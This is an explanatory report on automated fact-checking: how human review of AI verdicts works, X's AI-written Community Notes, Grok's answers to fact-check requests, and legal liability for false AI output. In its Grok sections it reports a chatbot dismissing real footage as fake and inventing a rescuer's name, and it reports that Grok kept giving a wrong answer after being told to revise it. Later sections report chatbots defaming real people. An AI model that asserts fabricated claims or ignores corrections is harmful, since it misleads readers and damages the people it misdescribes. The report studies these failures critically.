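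Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real, with and without a chatbot. Their accuracy rose by 21 per cent with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3 per cent from the start. Each unaided test had only a few new items, and the participants weren't fact-checkers, who have more skill to lose but also more practice. A newsroom can guard against this decline by having every reviewer research some claims from scratch each month.

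### Fourteen hours of review

Caulfield's agent checked 82 photos overnight. At ten minutes per check, reviewing them all would take nearly 14 hours. An editor who did nothing else for eight hours would finish 48, and if the agent produced another 82 every night, the backlog would grow by 34 a day. To finish all 82 in one eight-hour day, the editor would have to review each in less than six minutes, but opening every source in a draft with nine takes about 18 minutes.

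The desk can add reviewers, publish fewer checks or review less carefully. The third choice is the one to watch for because it has no immediate drawback.

What review achieves depends on the share of errors it catches:

remaining error rate = machine's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If a machine gets 10 per cent of 1,000 verdicts wrong and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of those 100 errors, 30 reach readers. That number would be 60 at the 40 per cent catch rate of Irons and colleagues' explanation group, and 19 at the paragraph group's 81 per cent.

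The formula applies only if the reviewer sees every check. If the editor reviews 48 of the 82 checks and the desk publishes the other 34 unread, a 70 per cent catch rate lowers the error rate only from 10 to 5.9 per cent. The formula also leaves out correct verdicts that the reviewer wrongly changes. In Si and colleagues' experiment, these cancelled the benefit of review.

The catch rate also changes when the machine improves. Suppose a new model halves the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, and the reviewer, who now meets errors half as often, relaxes and catches 40 per cent of them instead of 70. The error rate after review is still 3 per cent (0.05 × 0.6), so readers gain nothing from the better model. The remaining errors are probably also harder to see, because a better model will tend to eliminate the obvious ones first.

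### Designing the review

Reviewers should see the evidence before the verdict. For Osborne's claim, the screen would show the claim and all four income comparisons, and the editor would enter a provisional verdict before the software revealed its own. The editor would then check the wording if the two verdicts matched, or would have to find out why if they differed. This takes longer than approving a draft, and no experiment described here has tested it on fact-checkers, but it follows from the results on anchoring and on passages. Order also mattered in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), which found that accuracy depended on which of two kinds of explanation people read first, although the pattern differed between claims about Covid and politics.

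The software should then require the reviewer to open each source before approving a draft, with the relevant passage highlighted inside the full document. Fact-checkers have asked in interviews for this kind of access, and people are much more likely to look at evidence when it is in the same window. Reviewers need the full document because participants in Irons and colleagues' study were most accurate with the whole text when answers summarised several parts of an article. Opening a page doesn't prove that the reviewer has read it, so the reviewer should also mark the sentence or table cell that supports each important statement.

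If a system can abstain on doubtful claims, reviewers can spend their time on those. How well it flags them can matter more than its overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. For 82 checks, that is 32 reviews against 24, a difference of 80 minutes if each review takes ten minutes.

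A desk has to plant errors to learn its catch rate, the share of errors its reviewers find. An editor takes some correct drafts, changes a date, swaps a source or removes a qualification, and slips them into the queue. The reviewers know that some drafts are altered but not which ones, and the software blocks those drafts from publication. If reviewers catch 140 of 200 planted errors over several months, their catch rate is about 70 per cent, give or take six points. If they catch 14 of only 20, it could be from 46 to 88 per cent. The desk can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If the same reviewers, at a 70 per cent catch rate, corrected 21 real errors in 300 drafts, there were probably about 30 in total, and about nine got through.

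The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Combining several models is therefore a good way to find more errors, though Litvak didn't count false alarms. It would help much less with a draft on Osborne's claim that left out three of the four comparisons. Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error the editor thought to plant, so the desk should copy its planted errors from its own past corrections.

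The desk's log of each check should cover the reviewer's work as well as the machine's searches and sources. It should record the model version, the draft verdict, the reviewer's provisional verdict, the sources the reviewer opened, the time spent and every change. When readers find a mistake, editors can use the log to tell whether the search missed a document, the model misread it or the reviewer let the error through. This is feasible at scale, since *GauntletScore* traced each of 29,320 automated verdicts to the stage that decided it. Editors can also use the log to spot careless review by looking for very quick approvals, much as Irons and colleagues discarded answers on articles that participants had finished in under 30 seconds.

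### Three hundred verdicts without an error

Some output, such as labels copied onto duplicate posts, will reach readers or be discarded without review, and the desk should audit a random sample of it. The desk can also review items that software picks out as suspicious, which finds more errors per hour than random sampling. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tested a checker of comments on scientific papers and found that the 5 per cent of comments that looked most suspicious contained errors two to three times as often as a random selection. But that 5 per cent would hold only 10 to 15 per cent of all the errors, so a desk that read nothing else would miss the rest and not know how many there were.

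A simulation of errors in American food-aid payments shows the value of also checking cases the AI did not flag. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), when the AI flagged 60 per cent of detectable errors, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review, which includes unflagged cases, raised the number of jurisdictions to 25.

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no errors, the desk can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 300 correct verdicts in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of items checked. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 items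 without an error, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes each.

A rate just under 1 per cent would still mean nearly 100 wrong verdicts in every 10,000. The result also covers only the mix of claims in the sample. If 20 of the 300 verdicts were about health, finding no errors in those 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to 14 per cent on health claims. The result no longer applies once the desk changes the model or an election brings in a different kind of claim. The calculation also assumes that the auditor misses nothing. If the auditor catches only 70 per cent of errors, the upper limit rises to about 1.4 per cent. Auditors should therefore research each claim afresh, without seeing the verdict, and be tested with planted errors too.

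### When review is a formality

Review is a formality if the reviewer has no time to open the sources, or sees only the verdict and the model's argument for it. The same is true if the reviewer lacks the skill to do the check by hand, or if rejecting a draft means missing a target while approving a bad one has no consequences. An organisation can test whether review is a formality by planting errors in some drafts. If reviewers approve the altered drafts about as often as the others, review isn't reducing the machine's error rate. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a very accurate system produces few drafts that should be rejected.

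An organisation that has never measured how many of the machine's errors its reviewers catch doesn't know whether review makes its verdicts more reliable. Until it measures this, it should assume that its published verdicts are about as reliable as the machine's drafts, and choose which claims to let the machine handle on that basis.

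## Automated fact-checks on social platforms

Machines already write public corrections on X, some with human review and some without. Automated accounts called AI note writers draft Community Notes, which appear under a post only if enough volunteers approve them. Grok, X's chatbot, answers anyone who tags it under a post and asks "is this true?" Only Grok's answers are fully automated, because nobody approves them before they appear.

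### From a flagged post to a visible note

The team that runs Community Notes at X gives the fullest account of the AI note writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The process starts when users request a note on a post or ask Grok whether the post is true. X sorts these posts into four feeds by strength of demand. The smallest feed gets about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest gets about 24,000, and a single question to Grok can qualify a post for it.

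A new AI writer must first submit 50 test notes for software to check. At least 95 per cent must have working links, at least 98 per cent must be free of abuse, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful. The software does not check whether the notes are true.

Writers that pass can submit notes for rating, up to a daily limit that depends on their hit rate:

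hit rate = (notes displayed − notes rejected) / all notes counted

The count leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with 25 notes displayed and 5 rejected out of 100 has a hit rate of 20 per cent and may submit 500 notes a day, the maximum. A writer with a hit rate of 10 per cent may submit 50 a day.

The busiest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a visible note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X, and each may draft up to three notes. Other models discard drafts that volunteers seem unlikely to approve. Over four weeks in June 2026, about 683,000 posts passed through the largest feed. The Community Writer kept 117,000 of them, drafted notes on 77,000 and submitted notes on 9,000. Volunteers approved notes on 946.

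The volunteers can see that a note is AI-written, and they rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The Community Writer checks the ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three ratings.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

If a simple majority could approve a note, the larger political camp would win every dispute. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which looks for approval from people who have disagreed about earlier notes. In simplified form, it treats each rating as a sum:

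predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings. People who rate notes similarly get similar viewpoint scores, which in practice correspond to left and right, even though nobody declares a party. A note appears if its helpfulness score passes a threshold.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean left and 20 lean right. All the left-leaning raters and none of the right-leaning ones find note A helpful, for 80 per cent approval overall. Note B is rated helpful by 80 per cent of the left-leaning raters and 70 per cent of the right-leaning ones, or 78 per cent overall. If we ignore differences in how lenient raters are, the algorithm attributes the difference between the camps to slant and scores each note by the average of the two camps' approval rates. B therefore scores 75 per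 cent and A only 50 per cent, although more raters found A helpful.

The system also holds back notes whose early support is sharply one-sided, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the programme by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. These notes stay in the category "needs more ratings", along with notes that hardly anyone has rated.

A note that confirms a post is accurate can't appear on X. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 such notes on posts that users had asked Grok about, and X displayed none of them.

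### Two studies with opposite results

Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to gather evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. Their paper, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compares its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

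Raters scored the AI notes higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was about 0.10 among raters in the political centre, nearly as large among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. But X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13.07 per cent compared with 18.02 per cent of the human ones.

Li and Bakker attribute the lower display rate to timing. Their AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at once. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI's. Early notes collect more ratings, and human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. Having fewer ratings makes a note less likely to be displayed, because the algorithm pulls every score towards zero until enough ratings outweigh the pull.

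In an invented example, raters' opinions justify a score of 0.5, the threshold for showing a note is 0.4, and the pull toward zero is as strong as ten extra ratings of zero. A note with 51 ratings scores 51 × 0.5 / 61, or 0.42, and appears. With only 22 ratings, the same note scores 22 × 0.5 / 32, or 0.34, and stays hidden.

To test the timing explanation, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. More of them would also have passed the threshold (2.40 against 1.89 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance. Timing is therefore a good but unproven explanation. The less favourable response from right-leaning raters may also have kept some AI notes hidden, since the algorithm penalises one-sided support.

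The R Street Institute found the opposite in public data from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0 per cent of the 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes.

The two studies contradict each other mostly because they counted different sets of human notes. R Street counted all of them, including those on obscure posts that few raters saw. Li and Bakker counted only those on posts that users had flagged and their AI writer had chosen, where human notes appeared about twice as often as human notes in general. R Street's human total also includes notes confirming that a post was accurate, which could never appear and which AI writers cannot submit. These made up 17.6 per cent of the total, and excluding them raises the human display rate from 8.9 to about 11 per cent.

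The AI figures also differ, because Li and Bakker tested one academic system, while R Street pooled two dozen systems of very uneven quality. R Street's figures better reflect how often an AI note reaches the public. For comparing AI and human writing, Li and Bakker's are better, because the AI and human notes were on the same posts. Neither study shows that AI notes are twice as good as people's.

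### What a "helpful" rating measures

Raters judge whether a note is useful, which is related to accuracy but not the same. Many of the AI notes that raters disliked were correct. In half of the "not helpful" ratings in R Street's data, raters complained that the note wasn't needed. One note accurately reported that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location.

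A popular note can also be wrong. The bridging algorithm filters out claims that only one side believes, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that neither side has a reason to look for, such as the wrong year for a photograph of a flood. When Li and Bakker's raters were less than fully satisfied with a note, they marked AI notes "incorrect" about as often as human notes (24.0 and 22.6 per cent). The AI notes did better on sources and neutral tone.

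Suppose 10 per cent of an AI writer's drafts are wrong. About 5 per cent of the visible notes will be wrong if raters approve wrong drafts half as often as right ones, and 10 per cent if raters can't tell the difference. A display rate of 18 per cent is compatible with both cases, so it doesn't show whether raters are filtering out errors.

X trained one of the Community Writer's two drafting models on what people had found helpful. Such training makes notes more persuasive, but it makes them more accurate only to the extent that raters notice errors.

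Some direct evidence suggests that the notes are accurate. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes on Covid vaccines accurate, and other work in which fact-checkers agreed with notes far more often than they disagreed. But this research covers notes from before X admitted AI writers. X could commission a newer test quite cheaply by asking professional fact-checkers to assess a few hundred visible notes, half of them written by AI, without telling them which.

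Most notes never get a decision. In R Street's data, 71.5 per cent of AI notes and 79.5 per cent of human notes still needed more ratings. R Street estimates that 7,040 AI notes went undecided simply because too few people rated them, and that 6,193 of these would have appeared with enough ratings. The estimate assumes that these notes are as good as the ones that reached a decision, which is doubtful because volunteers choose what to rate and may skip notes that look pointless.

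The raters still stop mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes two AI notes written during Donald Trump's second term, one stating that his presidency had ended in January 2021 and another calling him a private citizen. Neither note appeared. Rejection rates have since become harder to interpret, because the Community Writer deletes many unpopular notes before raters can formally reject them.

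### Half the notes from one operator

AI writers have taken over much of X's Community Notes programme within a year. Indicator reported that they wrote about 11 per cent of visible notes in December 2025 and 18 per cent in early January. It later found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Its tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows the AI share peaking at 58.84 per cent on 5 May. That figure includes collaborative notes, which an AI system drafts at a contributor's request and people then refine.

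R Street warned in the spring that unknown operators could come to control much of what users see. Indicator described the note-writing accounts as anonymous and their operators as hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues disclosed in September that the biggest operator is X itself, whose Community Writer runs under several accounts and produced 52 per cent of all visible notes in June.

That disclosure removes some of the worry about anonymity, and X has published the software so that outsiders can inspect it. But it makes the concentration more serious. When many people write notes, their mistakes tend to differ. If the Community Writer handles a language badly or relies too heavily on one source, the same mistake can turn up in half the notes. The models that write its notes and several of those that reject them are versions of Grok, so they may share the same weaknesses. X's public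 data distinguishes AI writers from human ones, and outsiders could use it to look for slant or repeated errors.

X describes AI notes as an addition to human ones, and the numbers mostly support this. The number of notes becoming visible each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42 per cent of the posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a human. But if the Community Writer's share was still 52 per cent in September, the number of visible notes from everyone else was 0.48 × 1.86, or about 89 per cent, of the total a year earlier. Human notes would therefore have fallen by at least 11 per cent. Indicator had found the programme in gentle decline before AI writers became common, so they may not be the cause.

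### What fact-checkers expected

For an article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Bozkurt and colleagues also asked their 29 fact-checkers about Community Notes. One participant called the system "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Many liked its reach, and some watched the notes for early leads on what was spreading. They complained that nobody knows who writes or rates the notes, that no common standards apply, and that notes on divisive subjects arrive late or never.

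Participants thought AI writers could summarise evidence quickly and spot claims that someone had already checked. They worried that the AI might invent sources and miss local context. One said that platforms' AI is programmed in one part of the world, but people everywhere use it. Participants wanted people to supervise anything an AI system wrote.

X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025, as the interviews were ending, so the fact-checkers were mostly judging a plan. R Street's later data on their complaints are mixed. On political subjects, 15.8 per cent of AI notes appeared, compared with 5.7 per cent of human notes, so AI writers seem better at winning agreement on divisive topics. Decisions on AI notes were only slightly faster in that period, with a median wait of 6.0 hours, compared with 6.3 for human notes.

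Many participants favoured having volunteers, with AI help, handle simple cases such as old pictures presented as new, while professionals investigated complex or dangerous claims. Someone or something has to sort the claims first. That can be hard, as it was in early 2026, when one of the most serious disputes of the year depended on whether a video was old.

### Asking Grok

Demand for instant answers is large. The researchers behind *@Grok Is This True?* counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, on X between February and September 2025. By March 2026, tens of thousands of users were asking Grok every day, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*

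Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone but the person who had asked. About 18 per cent of requests were for verification and 37 per cent for other information. Three quarters of users had asked Grok only once.

Grok's great advantage is speed. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked it to verify in January and February 2026. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Only 968 of the posts, or 3.3 per cent, ever carried a visible note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. The comparison is slightly biased in Grok's favour, because the researchers selected only posts that users had asked Grok about. Still, a seven-hour delay matters, because notes have historically appeared after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement is over,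 according to findings cited in *Needs More Ratings*.

It is harder to establish how often the answers are right. Grok-3 agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, which was less than 60 per cent of the time. *@Grok Is This True?* also compared the two chatbots on the same posts. They agreed on 52.6 per cent, and on 13.6 per cent one answered "true" and the other "false". In those cases at least one was wrong, unless the claim was too vague to have an answer. Versions of Grok that the researchers used through its programming interface matched the fact-checkers better than the public bot did, so how X set up the public bot may explain some of its weakness.

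Tests that use known falsehoods give conflicting results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put ten false news claims to 11 chatbots in January, which repeated them more than 28 per cent of the time. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. The models and subjects differed, so the better result may not reflect progress. NewsGuard's test also can't detect excessive suspicion, because a chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score.

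*@Grok Is This True?* also reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that an answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A correct answer may therefore persuade some readers less if they know it came from Grok.

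### Real footage dismissed as fake

Grok's best-documented errors occurred during wars and shootings, when reliable reports are scarce. In June 2025, after Iran struck Israel, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views, DFRLab found. Grok's replies alternated between denying the destruction and confirming it, sometimes within the same minute, according to Arab News. Some placed the fake airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

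After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok misidentified Ahmed al Ahmed, the man who had wrestled a gun from one of the attackers. It also falsely claimed that a victim's injuries were staged, as The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports. Some of Grok's replies credited the rescue to "Edward Crabtree". Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* traces that name to an apparently AI-generated news site registered on the day of the attack.

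On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the American and Israeli attacks. Users asked Grok where a video of the damage came from. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) documents three answers within about a day: Peshawar in 2014, Kabul in 2021 and, correctly, Minab. When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar answer, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the video. Grok also attributed pictures of the victims' freshly dug graves to Jakarta, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026).

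Correcting Grok in public did not always work. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes how Grok identified a real video of fire running along a Tehran street as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. Users attached notes to Grok's reply and supplied the 2017 footage for comparison. X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer in line with the note, but its next reply still gave the wildfire as the source. RTÉ also reports that on 5 March X's owner, Elon Musk, encouraged people to use Grok to "fact check" any post.

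In many of these errors, Grok told people that real footage was old or came from somewhere else. In August 2025 it said a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza was taken in Yemen in 2018, and people publicly accused a French politician who had shared the picture of spreading disinformation. Community Notes can't easily repair this damage. Users can attach a note to Grok's reply, but X doesn't display notes confirming that the original post is real.

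A list of striking failures doesn't give an error rate, because journalists rarely write about correct answers. Mantzarlis advises strongly against relying on Grok for breaking news, but notes research suggesting that it may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of requests. Even a 5 per cent error rate would produce 1,000 wrong answers a day if Grok received 20,000 requests daily, and these errors would probably cluster around the events that people most urgently want to understand.

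### Machines citing machines, and fact-checkers

Errors can also pass between the two systems on X. In October 2025, the American channel MSNBC posted a video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI note writer drafted a note that wrongly dated the video to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on the false claim in a post he later deleted, CJR reports. Grok repeated the error and cited the unapproved draft as support, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. The approval rule kept the note from appearing under the post, but it couldn't keep the draft private because contributors have to see a draft to rate it.

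Grok may also draw people away from writing notes. According to Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that Community Notes had fewer requests, contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch on X than projected from the earlier trend. Other changes at the time could have contributed. Bobek and colleagues found that questions to Grok did not predict whether a post would later attract corrections.

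Both systems depend on professional reporting. R Street found that AI notes often cite Reuters, the BBC, Snopes, AFP's fact-checks and PolitiFact. In Li and Bakker's sample, 3.9 per cent of AI notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7 per cent of human notes. Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, 560 times in 17 languages during the war in Iran, as of 8 April, according to Factnameh's publisher, ASL19. Factnameh had traced key footage to the school in Minab, and Grok repeatedly used its findings.

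Chatbots can correct their mistakes when they have access to fact-checks. In a test by Full Fact, Grok and one Gemini model later used its fact-checks to answer correctly about AI-generated images of Earth, though two other Gemini models still got them wrong. But ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6 per cent of fact-checking organisations blocked the software that AI companies use to collect web pages, and 22.6 per cent didn't know whether they did. Blocking this software stops chatbots from summarising articles for readers who then never visit the site, but it also leaves chatbots to answer from whatever else they can find.

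## Who answers for a wrong verdict

Grok's mistaken reply about the photograph from Gaza led people to accuse a French politician of spreading disinformation. Nobody at X had approved the reply. If a newspaper had made the mistake, the politician could have complained to the editor, but it is much less clear who would handle a complaint about Grok.

Accountability means that an identifiable party must give reasons for a verdict, correct it if it is wrong and bear the consequences. The argument that full automation would leave nobody accountable has four premises:

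1. A published verdict can harm the person it judges and mislead readers.
2. Somebody must therefore be able to give the reasons, correct the error and bear the consequences.
3. A system acting alone cannot do this, and its operator may be anonymous, unable to explain the output or too busy to correct it.
4. A machine repeats its errors in large numbers, and often in the same direction.

The conclusion is that a person should approve every verdict before publication.

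A current model can list its sources and rewrite an article when someone points out a mistake, so the claim that a system can't answer for itself is partly out of date. But it has no money to pay damages and no job to lose, so the consequences have to fall on a person or an organisation. The main dispute is whether anyone can find the people behind the system, and whether those people can answer for a verdict they never saw.

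### One mistake in three places

Suppose Jana Keller, a councillor in a German town, posts that she has never taken money from a local property developer. Software searches company records, finds a payment to a different Jana Keller and concludes that the councillor's denial is false. Readers will think she lied, and perhaps that she is corrupt.

If a newsroom publishes this verdict, Keller at least knows whom to call. The IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* describes the standards member organisations must meet, and independent assessors test applicants against 31 criteria. Members must identify their significant evidence in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. They must check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant. They must also try, where possible, to contact the person who made the claim. A phone call to Keller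 would probably have exposed the mix-up.

Members must also publish a corrections policy, correct mistakes openly and tell readers they can report violations of the Code to the IFCN. The Code doesn't mention AI or require a person to approve each verdict. But it does require members to state who exercises editorial control, which suggests that it expects someone to do so.

Fact-checkers' practice is weaker than their rules. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) studied the 62 members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which has a similar code. Between January 2024 and October 2025, 19 members published no corrections, and 42 published a total of 490. In a sample of 299 corrections, only 19 per cent changed the verdict or the method behind it. About two thirds did not identify who was responsible for the error, and just two attributed it to a journalist.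 More than a third did not explain the cause.

If that sample is typical, the whole network admitted about 90 substantial mistakes in nearly two years. That could mean that fact-checkers make few substantial mistakes, or that many go uncorrected. The study counted published corrections, so it can't distinguish between the two. It also found that when fact-checkers name a responsible party, they nearly always name the organisation. A company that runs an automated system could accept responsibility in the same way.

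Keller can also sue the newsroom. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 20.4 per cent of organisations (28 of 137) faced legal action over their journalism in 2025, up from 16.4 per cent in 2024. The survey doesn't show how many of them had made a mistake. People sometimes sue over correct verdicts, so an organisation needs someone who can explain the evidence for those too.

Suppose a social platform copies the newsroom's verdict onto Keller's post as a label and shows the post to fewer people. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated means, identify the rule and explain how to appeal. Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain free of charge.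 The platform can't decide her complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision.

European law therefore lets a machine make the first decision as long as people are involved in the appeal. But these rights mostly protect users whose own posts a platform has restricted. If the label goes on a supporter's post about Keller, the supporter gets the statement of reasons. It is also doubtful whether a label counts as a restriction if the post loses no reach. A reviewer who only confirms that the post matches the fact-check will reject Keller's complaint, because the error is in the fact-check.

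The platform and the newsroom may then refer Keller to each other. Botan (2026) found in *Accountability in name only* that fact-checkers have limited insight into how their work influences platforms' decisions. Even if the newsroom corrects its article within an hour, it may be unable to tell her whether the platform has removed the labels.

A chatbot's answer is the hardest to challenge. If someone privately asks a chatbot whether Keller's denial is true, Keller may never learn of the reply. If she does, she can't easily confirm that it has been corrected, because the next person to ask may get a different answer.

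In January 2026 an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places with its search results, described a German publishing house as known for dubious business practices and as luring customers into subscription traps. It also connected the publisher with other companies. The Munich regional court found that none of the linked pages made that connection, and that the law firm's warning cited as a source did not mention the publisher (LG München I, 2026).

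The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they submitted. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court issued an injunction on 28 May, 115 days after the first complaint. By then, newer summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind, and Google told the court that machine learning had revised the text.

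### Suing over a machine's words

The Munich court held Google directly liable for the summary. German courts normally require a search engine to act against other people's pages only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation, but the judges reasoned that the summary was Google's own statement because the system had evaluated the search results, reorganised them and added claims that the pages did not contain. They held Google responsible for the output because it had chosen to offer the system and controlled its algorithms.

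Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that being able to check a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to open every link. They also noted that if Google weren't liable, a victim might have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages hadn't made the false statement.

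No employee had approved the summary, and under this branch of German law the publisher did not have to prove fault. The ruling is therefore good evidence that an operator can be legally responsible for output that no person has read. The court ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay 80 per cent of the court costs. It awarded no damages because the publisher had asked only for an injunction.

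Google announced that it would appeal the ruling, according to ASIS International. But *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes three other German rulings that reach similar conclusions, including one from Hamburg about a chatbot's fabrication. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the question in an appeal from Hamm.

People who sue in the United States have had less success so far. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that AI companies can't rely on Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, when their own systems generate the statement. A claimant still has to prove defamation, which is difficult, as the radio host Mark Walters discovered. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group.

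A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Walters in May 2025. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a review of five disputes by the Taiwanese news outlet 報新聞, summarises the court's reasons. The court found that Riehl had not believed the answer and that an ordinary reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. It also found that Walters could not show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered any loss.

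The other four disputes had produced no award of damages by mid-November 2026:

- The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over claims by its chatbot that he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and invented answers.
- Starbuck then sued Google. Claims Journal (2026) reports his allegations that its chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault and offered arguments for executing him. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, as recorded in the Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), but has not decided whether Google is liable.
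- Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over an AI Overview which falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Customers cancelled contracts, and Wolf River wants more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A federal court sent the case back to a state court in January 2026.
- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal. He had in fact exposed the scandal. He did not sue in the end.

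Walters's case is a weaker guide to automated fact-checking than it looks. OpenAI benefited because a sceptical journalist knew he was reading a chatbot's unreliable summary. A service that publishes verdicts asks people to believe them, so it would find it harder to argue that no reasonable reader would do so. If it warned readers not to rely on its verdicts, it would have a better defence, but the verdicts would be much less useful.

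Suing is slow and expensive, even with a good claim. Keller would have to find the false verdict, save a copy, hire a lawyer and perhaps prove a loss. A company with cancelled contracts can calculate its losses more easily than a councillor whose neighbours have stopped trusting her.

### Disclosing the machine or taking responsibility

European law also encourages publishers to put their names to AI-written text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explain that Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text they publish on matters of public interest. This rule would normally cover an automated fact-check.

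Publishers don't have to disclose the use of AI if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. In its guidance, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance, which must include checking the facts, by someone with relevant knowledge and judgement. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't qualify. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies.

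Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also be ultimately legally responsible for the publication, and the publisher should make that party's identity and contact details easy to find. Under the rule, a newsroom could still publish thousands of unreviewed verdicts if it disclosed that AI had written them. To omit the disclosure, it would need real review and a responsible party whom Keller could contact.

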